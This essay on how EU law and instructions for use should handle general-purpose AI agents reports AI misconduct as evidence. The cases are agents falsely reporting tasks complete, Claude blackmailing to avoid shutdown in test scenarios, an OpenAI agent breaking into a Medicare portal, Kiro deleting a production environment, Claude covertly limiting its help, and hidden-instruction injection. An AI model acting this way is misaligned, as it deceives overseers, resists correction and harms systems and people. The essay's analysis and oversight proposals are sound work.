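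A provider can state an agent's permissions as fact only if software outside the model enforces them. Nannini and colleagues point out that a system prompt telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. In their example, an agent that summarises email only needs to read the inbox, so the software connecting it to the mail server should offer no command for sending or deleting. The provider can then truthfully write that the agent cannot send email.

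OpenAI's safeguards called for Operator, an early browsing agent, to ask the user before buying anything. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The journalist had asked it only to compare prices, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure. "Asks before buying" described how OpenAI wanted Operator to behave. This would have been true if the payment software had refused every purchase the user had not confirmed.

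Claims about logs need similar care. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. If the log contains only the agent's account, the claim "we record everything the agent does" is false. For it to be true, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls has to write the log.

A vendor that runs its agent on another company's model also has less control over model changes. If that company can withdraw the model with one month's notice, the vendor cannot honestly promise its own customers three months' notice.

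### Success rates and their conditions

A provider can honestly publish a success rate if it states the type of task and the agent's operating limits (its tools, data, permissions, budget and approval steps). In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* to an agent that hacked into several computer systems, one expert warned that a system may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. A success rate published without these details therefore doesn't describe any particular product.

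The customer can copy some of the test conditions. If the agent matched invoices in the provider's test with read-only access and a budget of two euros per invoice, the accounts department can choose the same settings. It can't control other conditions, such as how many suppliers send scans, and can only compare them with the provider's test files. Instructions should distinguish the settings a customer can copy from the facts about its work that it needs to check.

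A provider can also attach so many conditions to a claim that it applies to almost nobody. A success rate for one-page invoices in a single currency from suppliers already in the database may be accurate, but few accounts departments could use it.

Claims about safeguards need conditions too. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a help page for developers, describes a service that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly, for instance when it transfers sensitive data. The service can stop a conversation, but it works asynchronously, so the agent may already have acted by the time it raises an alarm. OpenAI warns that monitoring "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity" and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The page comes close to giving deployers what they need, though a figure for how often the monitor misses issues would improve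 it.

### Promises that no provider can support

To promise that an agent is fit for any task, a provider would need evidence about tasks nobody has thought of yet. Syed and colleagues list this open-endedness among the features that distinguish agents from conventional machine-learning systems. Agents meet situations their designers did not anticipate, so they have to be safe in situations beyond those in their training.

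A provider also cannot promise that its agent will take no unintended actions. Permissions can rule out particular actions, but an agent can still do damage with those it is allowed to take. Syed and colleagues give one example in which an agent deletes active files because they match the word "old". The agent would stay within its permissions, because it was allowed to delete files.

Testing does not close this gap. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has tools, long-term goals or conflicting instructions. OpenAI had this problem with an internal model that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company said that during limited internal use it saw unwanted behaviour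 that its "existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by an AI evaluator, includes 24 incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI described in their own publications. The evaluator cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice. A provider that has seen no unintended actions can say so and give the number of tasks it checked, but it cannot promise that none will occur.

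The simplest case is a use that nobody has tested, because there is no performance measurement to report. The provider can truthfully write, "We have not tested this agent on job applications," and an employer can act on that.

A provider could still offer to pay for the damage if its agent fails at a task. Customers might value this more than any forecast, and the provider can keep the promise as long as it has the money. But a promise to pay isn't evidence that the agent will succeed, and the provider shouldn't present it as evidence in the instructions.

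### An inventory of the agent's actions

Nannini and colleagues propose a way to describe an agent without listing its uses. Because legal duties follow from an agent's external actions, they want the provider to start with a complete inventory of those actions, the data involved, the connected systems and everyone whose rights are at stake.

In practice, the provider would check whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, interfaces with a connected product such as a smart thermostat, publishes or moderates content on an online platform, or operates in a regulated sector such as medicine or finance. The answers indicate which EU laws apply besides the AI Act.

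| Action | Data | Connected system | People it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit files | Whatever is in the selected folders | The company's file server | Anyone the files describe |
| Send email | Messages, attachments and contacts | The mail server | Colleagues, customers and strangers |
| Change appointments | Times, places and participants | The calendar | Everyone invited |
| Use web pages | Whatever the agent reads, types or uploads | Any website | Unknown |

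The provider can complete the first column because an agent acts on the outside world only through tools, and somebody has to connect each tool. To that extent, the provider can list the agent's possible actions, such as sending email, without knowing whether a customer will send payment reminders or rejection letters.

The last column is much weaker because "anyone the files describe" could mean suppliers, patients or job applicants, and the provider cannot narrow it down until the customer selects a folder. The question about regulated sectors has the same problem. A provider could fill in the actions and the standard connections, and the deployer could then add its own data and the people affected.

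Even an incomplete inventory can reveal dangerous combinations. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance from February 2026 in which Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and also takes autonomous action that affects individuals. An office agent that reads applications from strangers, holds their personal details and sends out rejections does all three. The employer could see from the inventory that a person should approve the rejections, even if the provider had never considered that the agent might be used for hiring.

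### Where the inventory fails

An agent can combine actions to produce effects that a list of those actions would not describe. Reading a personnel file and sending an email are ordinary office actions, but together they can leak somebody's salary. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent with *k* tools can follow up to *k*^*n* different paths in *n* steps. Ten tools and six steps allow a million paths, so no provider could test or describe them all.

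Some tools are also too broad to describe in one line. "Runs code" covers anything a program can do with the files and network connections available to it. For such a tool, the provider has to list limits instead of actions, for example that the code runs on a copy of the files, has no internet access and stops after ten minutes. The provider can state these limits as facts if software enforces them.

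Web browsing is harder to limit because the website determines what a click does. The same action can open a page, place an order or submit a tax return. A provider could restrict the agent to approved websites, but a customer who bought it for research would lose much of what they paid for. The provider could also block payments and uploads by default, but the agent could still submit many forms.

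The list can also go out of date. A customer may connect its payroll system a month after the purchase, and some agents find and connect to new tools while they work. Nannini and colleagues warn that the provider's assessment then covers only a snapshot of the tools, which the agent "may have already left behind". They suggest recording versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals. For instructions, the simplest answer is a page in the product that always shows the current tools, and a rule that no new tool works until an administrator approves it. The provider can then truthfully state that no tool will be added without the customer's knowledge, even though it can't describe tools that someone else will add later.

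### Statements of intended behaviour

Some developers publish documents on how they want a model to behave, whatever its task. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains what character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, and why. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more explicit rules, including an order of priority for instructions from OpenAI, application developers and users. By default, instructions that the model finds in a file or on a web page have no authority. If an applicant hides the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV, the model should treat them as part of the CV.

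Rules about an agent's behaviour suit a general-purpose agent because they apply whether it is handling invoices or job applications. A provider can settle an agent's intended purpose in law by declaring that it is for office work. It cannot establish an intended behaviour this way, because its declaration that the agent ignores hidden instructions may be wrong.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tests how far training can make such statements true. It returns to the fictional dilemmas in which Claude had blackmailed people to avoid a shutdown, and concludes that the main cause was a gap in its training. Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. A description of the model's good behaviour in conversation would therefore have misled anyone who gave it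 access to an email account.

The researchers then retrained older Claude models, first on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

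Training on a quite different set of examples worked equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice based on the constitution. This set had 3 million tokens, or fragments of text, compared with about 85 million in the larger set. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

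In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers expect larger sets of documents to reduce the rate further. Since the scenarios were designed to tempt the model, the 19 percent rate does not predict how often it would resort to blackmail in an office. But the result shows that a model can learn from a behaviour document and still act against it.

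Kutasov and colleagues also show why a good test score can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models. If Anthropic had published only the blackmail score, customers would have overestimated how well the model behaved elsewhere.

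In a test using a single fictional scenario, an older Claude model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is limited evidence, but a vendor that sells an agent under its own brand should repeat the behaviour tests under the new name.

Some of the training methods that Kutasov and colleagues tested carried over well to new situations, while others hardly did. A provider cannot tell which kind it has used without testing the agent in settings that differ from its training.

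Providers can also look for departures from intended behaviour after release. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where a user's mood worsened and check whether the assistant's behaviour might be the reason. It does this only where users' settings let it use their data to improve its models. An office that has refused this permission benefits less, because OpenAI does not search that office's conversations for problems.

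Sometimes an agent doesn't behave as customers expect because of a choice its provider made. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its Fable and Mythos models that Claude would detect requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026). A customer who had read only a general statement about helpful behaviour could not have known why the results were poor. Instructions should list every such deliberate limit, and the agent should tell the user when one applies.

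Instructions for use should therefore list intended behaviour among the conditional claims. "We train the agent to report files it cannot open" describes the provider's training, but a deployer also needs to know how often the agent reported such files in a test.

### The Medicare breach and the duty to notify

An honest warning that an agent may do something unintended does not help a customer find out whether it has done so. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal with figures on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

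OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had learned of it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

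Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The tabled documents and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) date it to June. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so no customer had instructions for it. But a company that bought a similar agent could ask it for a report on medical spending and have no reason to suspect that some of the figures came from a break-in. In the Medicare case, the government did not detect the breach either. Only the developer found it, by searching its records.

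Instructions should therefore include a commitment to notify, and the Medicare case suggests what it needs to contain:

- **A deadline.** The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU code of practice allows model makers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when they become aware of it.
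- **Regular searches.** A deadline that starts with awareness would not have covered the weeks before OpenAI reviewed its records. The provider also has to commit to looking.
- **Named recipients.** Reports under the code go to authorities. The customer and the owner of the affected system need to hear directly, at an address that somebody monitors.
- **Enough detail to act on.** Australian officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what information developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

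Organisations other than AI companies can also be slow to notify. Services Australia itself took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the country's privacy regulator, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A clause promising notification "without undue delay" would probably do little to shorten such delays.

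OpenAI has since begun to disclose more. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary and mainly informs researchers, officials and the public. It could also cover cases that the EU code misses, because an agent can misbehave without causing a security incident or measurable harm.

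Providers could object that reporting every odd step would give customers too many reports to read. A reasonable threshold would be to report only when the agent exceeds its permissions, or enters or changes somebody else's system without authorisation. This would clearly cover breaking into a government server, but not opening the wrong folder within the agent's permissions.

### A specimen page

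The following page is for Fennick, an invented office agent, and all its figures are invented too. A commitment counts as a fact here if the provider can keep it by its own efforts.

| Fennick 3.1: instructions for use, issued 2 November 2026 | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Fennick carries out office tasks that you describe in writing. We do not offer it for ranking or assessing job applicants, or for any other use in Annex III of the AI Act. | Fact |
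| It can read and edit files in folders you select, draft emails, read your calendar and open websites on your approved list. | Fact |
| It cannot send email, delete files or make payments unless an administrator switches on the tool. | Fact |
| New tools work only after an administrator approves them. The Tools page shows the current list. | Fact |
| Our software, not the agent, logs every tool call. You can read the log for 12 months. | Fact |
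| The Stop button blocks further tool calls. It cannot reverse completed ones. | Fact |
| We give 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, and publish new results for the tests below. | Fact |
| In October 2026, version 3.1 matched 94 percent of 1,200 typed invoices to the right order, averaged over five runs. It matched 85 percent correctly in all five. It had read-only access and no human help. | Conditional claim |
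| On 300 scanned invoices, with the same settings, it matched 61 percent. | Conditional claim |
| We train Fennick to report files it cannot open. It did so in 371 of 400 tests with one damaged file in a folder of 50. | Conditional claim |
| We train it to pause if you request an excluded use. It paused for 170 of 200 such requests in English. | Conditional claim |
| It sometimes reports a task as finished when the last step has failed. Check the log before you rely on the result. | Warning |
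| It may take steps you did not intend, using any tool you have switched on. Require approval for actions you cannot undo. | Warning |
| Emails, files and web pages can contain hidden instructions. Our defences do not stop all of them. | Warning |
| We have not tested other tasks. Try Fennick first on past cases where you know the right answer. | Warning |
| Tools that you add can change any of these results. | Warning |
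| We search our records weekly for breaches of permissions and unauthorised access to other systems. We notify your security contact, and the owner of any affected system, within 72 hours of finding one. | Fact |

Fennick's instructions would not give the manager with two hundred applications a success rate for ranking them, because the provider has none. She would learn that the provider excludes this use, that the agent does badly with scanned invoices, and that it doesn't always report files it can't open. The AI Act would probably not require the provider to give her any of this information if it excluded the use in all its materials.

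A customer can check several of the facts in an afternoon, for instance by asking Fennick to send an email while the sending tool is off. The customer cannot check the success rates unless the provider shares some of the test files. Even a sample of 50 invoices would help the accounts department judge whether its own invoices resemble those in the test.

### The blanket disclaimer and the undated score

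A provider that finds this page too long or too frank might replace all the warnings with one sentence: "AI can make mistakes, and the customer is responsible for verifying all outputs." That is true of every agent on the market, so the customer learns nothing from it about this one. If the provider knows that its agent reports failed steps as finished, the sentence is also dishonest, because it hides that specific fault behind a general warning. And verifying every output would leave the customer little reason to buy an agent.

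Nannini and colleagues consider a blanket statement that a system "is not intended for high-risk use" insufficient if the system's design makes such uses technically trivial. A reader can test any disclaimer by asking whether a competitor could print it unchanged. A competitor usually couldn't do that with "Does badly with scanned invoices", because the provider had to examine its own agent before writing it.

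The undated score, like the blanket disclaimer, is too broad to be informative. A marketing department could take the results in the specimen and advertise "94 percent accuracy on office tasks". The number is real, but the claim extends it to calendars, letters and everything else in an office. It also omits that the agent matched only 61 percent of the scans and got only 85 percent of the typed invoices right every time.

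Leaving out the date and version can also mislead customers, because providers often replace models, and the new model may be better or worse at matching invoices. A customer who sees "October 2026, version 3.1" next to a score for an agent now on version 3.4 knows to ask for new results. Without the date and version, an old score on the website still looks current.

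## What could a law ask for in place of a list of uses?

A provider that excludes hiring as a use in all its materials would probably owe a personnel manager none of the information on Fennick's page. To require the provider to give it to her, lawmakers would need a trigger other than the uses a provider names. Laws on chemicals, defective products and automated decisions contain some possible triggers. Researchers have also proposed relying less on advance descriptions and more on monitoring agents while they work.

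### Letting customers add to the list

The maker of a solvent cannot foresee every use of its product either. Customers may use it to thin paint or clean circuit boards. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), therefore lets customers add uses to the supplier's list.

Article 37 gives a customer the right to tell its supplier in writing how it uses a substance. The minimum is a "brief general description of use", according to reachonline.eu's copy of *Article 37*. The customer must also provide enough information for the supplier to write an exposure scenario, which sets out the conditions for safe use, such as quantities, ventilation and protective gloves. The supplier must then cover the use or advise against it. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, says a supplier may also decline a use that makes no commercial sense, but must then stop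 selling the substance for that use.

A customer that uses a chemical outside the supplier's conditions must assess the risks itself, unless it takes stricter precautions than the supplier recommends. It has six months to report its plans to the EU's chemicals agency and twelve months to finish the assessment, according to *Downstream Users*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority.

Under a similar rule for agents, the manager with two hundred applications would tell the vendor that she wants to rank applicants for office jobs. The vendor could test the agent on this task and send her the results with conditions, such as having a recruiter read every application the agent ranks near the bottom. If the vendor advised against the use, her employer would have to assess it before going ahead. Either way, somebody would have to examine the ranking, whereas under the AI Act a clear exclusion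 can leave nobody with that duty. The vendor could also reuse its results for the next employer that asked.

The main weakness is that this process is too slow for agents. A factory seldom changes how it uses a solvent, but the manager may think of the ranking at nine o'clock and want her shortlist by ten. A vendor with a popular agent would also receive thousands of reports, although it could group similar uses, as REACH allows suppliers to do. Nor could the vendor easily stop selling an agent "for hiring" when one subscription covers every use. It would have to block the hiring requests it recognised, and it would miss some.

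REACH spares customers that use less than one tonne of a substance a year from making their own assessment. Lawmakers would need a different measure for agents, perhaps the number of people a use affects. That could exempt a firm that ranks eight applicants a year but not a recruitment agency that ranks eight thousand. The measure would still be crude, because a bad decision about even one person can do serious harm.

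### Judging an agent by its foreseeable uses

The EU's new product liability rules give much less weight to a maker's own list of uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was at fault. It covers software, including cloud software, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

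A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, along with its instructions, its ability to learn and other circumstances. Foreseeable use includes the use the maker declares, the ordinary use the design suggests, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

An agent that can open a folder of CVs and rank them has a foreseeable use in hiring, whatever its terms of service say. Warnings would not protect the vendor either, because the directive rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The vendor also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. These rules deal well with a vendor that excludes a use on paper while its agent still does it. They also give vendors a reason to test uses they would rather not name.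 According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which is quite close to the problem with agents.

Foreseeability alone does not make a vendor liable, since the claimant must still show a defect, some damage and that the defect caused the damage. If foreseeability were enough, the vendor of a general-purpose agent could be liable for nearly any harm connected with a customer's use of it.

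But the directive would not help the two hundred applicants. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, privacy infringements or purely financial losses by themselves. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. If an agent wipes the only copy of someone's family photos, the owner may have a claim, but a firm that loses its customer records the same way has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

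Liability also comes too late to help the manager decide whether to use the agent. The threat of claims may lead a vendor to test more, but the vendor does not have to show anyone the results unless a court orders it to. A vendor can also generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge at the time. Agents have many undiscovered weaknesses, so vendors will probably try this defence often.

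### Colorado's change of course

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers to give deployers a general statement of an AI system's "reasonably foreseeable uses", but the legislature later removed that requirement. The bill covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

The legislature repealed that act before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires a statement of "intended uses" instead, along with known harmful uses, known limitations and instructions for appropriate use and human review. The governor signed it on 14 May, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's summary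 from May, noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The new act narrows the developer's duties further, to cases where a company markets, configures, sells or licenses its system to influence such decisions. A vendor that sells a general office agent and never mentions hiring would therefore probably have nothing to disclose. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines would class the same agent as high-risk because the vendor never mentioned hiring.

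The deployer's duties, however, depend on what the system does. An employer that lets an agent's ranking influence its hiring must tell applicants so, whatever the vendor wrote. If it rejects someone, it must explain the agent's part in the decision in plain language within thirty days. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must offer if commercially reasonable.

The act exempts some conversational tools whose use policy bans such decisions, but only if no "person" intends to use them that way. That person could be the employer, so the exemption probably would not apply when a manager deliberately asks for a ranking, even if the vendor's terms ban it.

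Rejected applicants in Colorado would thus learn about a ranking even if an excluded agent made it, while the AI Act may not guarantee them that information. The manager would be worse off, because she would have to explain the ranking although the vendor owed her no information about how the agent produces it.

### A declaration by the deployer

Since the customer chooses the task, a law could make the customer describe it. Before an agent started on a new kind of work, the deployer would record the task, the people it affects and the agent's operating limits. For the two hundred applications, the declaration might read:

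- **Task:** rank applications for one sales job
- **People affected:** the applicants
- **Data:** one folder, which the agent can read but not change
- **Tools:** no email and no web browsing
- **Budget:** ten euros
- **Approval:** a recruiter reads every application outside the top thirty before anyone sends a rejection

The vendor would still supply general instructions, such as a list of the actions the agent can take. But it would no longer have to guess how the agent would be used, and the employer would have to think about that before starting to use the agent.

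Colorado's 2024 act contained a version of this idea. It would have required deployers to assess a system's impact at least once a year, starting with a statement of its purpose, intended use cases and deployment context. After a substantial modification, they would also have had to disclose how far their use had departed from what the developer intended. The 2026 act dropped the assessment before any company had to write one, so nobody knows whether these statements would have helped.

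The AI Act requires a similar assessment from some deployers of high-risk systems, though not from ordinary private employers. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticizes the Act for treating the assessment as a periodic exercise, even though an agent's way of making decisions can change with use.

The case for a declaration is that it puts the duty on the organisation that knows the most about the task. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions. A deployer decides much of this when it sets up the agent.

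Deployers can be as vague as vendors, though. If employers may declare the purpose as "office work", most of them will. Software could prevent some of this by turning the declaration into access settings, so that an agent without access to the applications folder cannot rank applicants. But these settings cannot enforce the purpose itself, because an agent that may read applications to schedule interviews also has the access it needs to rank applicants.

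### Records and monitoring during use

A law could also require that people be able to see what agents do, instead of relying on predictions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines three ways to do this: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and logs that investigators can read afterwards.

Gardhouse and Oueslati describe two incidents that suggest what these measures could do. In February 2026, a volunteer on a software project rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then wrote and published an article attacking him. With an identifier, he could have found out whom to contact about the agent. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional cloud outage. Engineers could use a log to explain such a deletion, but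 not to undo it. A monitor would have helped only if it had stopped the command before it ran.

The AI Act already requires logs for high-risk systems. A broader rule could require them for any agent that acts outside its own software, whatever its provider calls it. Gardhouse and colleagues make the case for such a shift. The Act attaches its duties to models and systems, which they call technical artefacts, and classifies them largely in advance. An agent that gains a new tool or moves to a new setting can become much more dangerous without gaining any new duties. (Kolt, one of the paper's three authors, also worked on *Visibility into AI Agents*, so the two papers are not fully independent.)

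They also note that the laws in California and New York avoid having to classify each agent, but may miss capable agents from smaller companies. They would rather have regulators look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and draw on the laws that already govern them, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. For example, a bank decides who may make payments from an account, and could apply similar rules to agents.

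Unlike a list, records can cover uses that nobody foresaw. But they can't help the manager decide whether to give the agent her applications. By the time she sees in a log that the agent skipped the scanned ones, the rejections may have gone out. It's also unclear how to undo many actions. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent placing orders may have no "safe state" to return to when somebody stops it.

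Anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave out the identifier and switch off the logs. Airlines, banks and other services could refuse agents without identifiers, but this would not stop an agent that passes as a person. When several companies' agents and tools contribute to an accident, each company may hold only part of the record.

### One agent that books travel

A single case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a thirty-person firm in Lisbon buys an agent that books business trips. An employee who uses a wheelchair has to attend a conference in San Jose, California. The agent books a non-refundable €900 flight to San José, Costa Rica, and does not request airport assistance.

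| Legal design | Before the booking | After the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Customers report their uses, as under REACH | The firm could report that some of its travellers need assistance. The vendor would have to test this or advise against it. | Nothing changes unless the firm reports the problem. |
| Liability for foreseeable use, as under the EU directive | The vendor has a reason to prevent injuries but owes the firm no information. | The firm gets nothing for the ticket. The employee could claim if a defect in the agent caused her an injury. |
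| Duties for listed decisions, as under Colorado's 2026 act | No duty, because travel is not a listed field. | No duty. |
| The deployer declares its limits | The firm requires approval for flights over €600. The agent stops, and whoever checks the request may notice the destination. | The firm can see whether the agent kept within the limits. |
| Identifiers, monitoring and logs | A monitor might notice that the calendar entry says California. | The log shows where the agent chose the wrong city, and the airline can see which firm's agent made the booking. |

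The spending limit catches the wrong flight only because the ticket was expensive, and a €500 ticket to Costa Rica would have gone through. Reporting the use is more likely to catch the missing assistance, which the firm could have predicted, than the confusion between two cities, which the firm would hardly have thought to report. The EU directive helps most if the employee gets hurt and least if the firm only loses money.

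### Cost and privacy

Liability is the easiest design for small deployers because they have nothing to file. Reporting a use to a vendor would take a few minutes, but if the vendor refused to cover that use, a firm of thirty people could not easily do its own assessment.

How much work declarations create depends on how often firms have to make them. Making one for every request would use up much of the time an agent saves. Making one for each kind of work would be manageable, and the Lisbon firm might need ten. Vendors could supply templates, but then every customer might sign the same text without reading it. Colorado's 2024 act would have reduced the work by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by accepting similar assessments made under other laws.

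Logs are easy to store but take a long time to read, and they can contain sensitive information. The log of the Lisbon booking would contain the employee's destination and dates, and perhaps that she uses a wheelchair. The log of the ranking would contain details from two hundred applications. An employer could use such records to watch its staff, and a vendor that collected them centrally would know a great deal about its customers' businesses. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that logs could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data.

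A law could reduce these risks by leaving the logs with the deployer, setting a date for deleting them and letting the vendor see extracts only when it investigates a fault. Software could also record each action without the content, for instance that the agent opened a file but not what the file said. This record would show that the agent skipped forty applications, but not why it ranked one applicant below another. Lawmakers would therefore have to choose between the applicants' privacy and their chance of an explanation.

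Reporting uses also reduces privacy, though less, because the customer has to tell its supplier what it is doing. Under REACH, a customer that wants to keep its use confidential can make its own assessment instead. Companies that buy agents from a possible competitor might want the same choice.

### Who could enforce each design?

The liability directive needs no regulator, because injured people can sue. Courts can order a vendor to disclose evidence and must presume that its product was defective if the vendor refuses. The same presumption applies if the product lacks legally required logs that would have protected against the harm. A duty to keep logs would therefore make liability claims easier to win, so the two designs would work better together.

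Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's 2026 act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation before suing. With so few staff, the state will probably depend on complaints from rejected applicants.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act lets people complain to an authority but not sue a company for breaching the Act itself. If the law added duties for reported uses, declarations or logs, officials would therefore do most of the enforcement. Declarations would be the easiest to check, since an inspector could compare a sample with the agent's settings and logs. Reported uses would be harder, because the inspector would have to judge whether the vendor's tests were good enough.

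No authority could watch every agent as it works, so vendors would have to do most of the monitoring, and officials would audit how well they did it. Even auditing takes specialists whom the EU struggles to hire. Gardhouse and colleagues report that technical salaries at the Commission's AI Office range from $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. They also found no clear plan for giving the Office the computing power it would need to test advanced models.

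### Does the AI Act need a new design?

Many lawyers and standards experts would say that AI agents don't need a special law, which might be out of date before it applied. The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents, and Nannini and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice. EU lawmakers defined AI systems by what they do so that they wouldn't have to revise the definition whenever the technology changed. The Act's duties on risk management, logging and human oversight already cover high-risk agents in principle, and technical standards can supply the detail. For example, the draft standard on risk management would require providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is.

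Gardhouse and Oueslati are more critical of the Act, but their immediate proposals are similar. They want the standards to explain how people can oversee autonomous agents, how agents should handle personal data that they collect continuously, and what accuracy means for tasks without a clear right answer. They also ask the AI Office to give makers of the most advanced models guidance on agents, including on risks that arise only when several agents interact. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these steps will be enough.

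Nannini and colleagues concede that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. It may be right for the law to keep such an agent off the market, since an agent whose actions nobody can trace probably shouldn't be ranking job applicants.

However, standards cannot solve the problem of the excluded use, because they only specify how a provider should fulfil a duty it already has. The Commission's guidelines can influence which agents are high-risk, but they cannot create duties for the rest.

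An amendment could require every vendor of a general-purpose agent to tell customers about its known failures, or every business that uses one to set operating limits before the agent starts. Neither duty would require a new definition of AI or a separate law for agents. The amendment would not have to take years to pass. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, just over seven months later. But that law mainly postponed duties, and companies would fight harder against one that added them.
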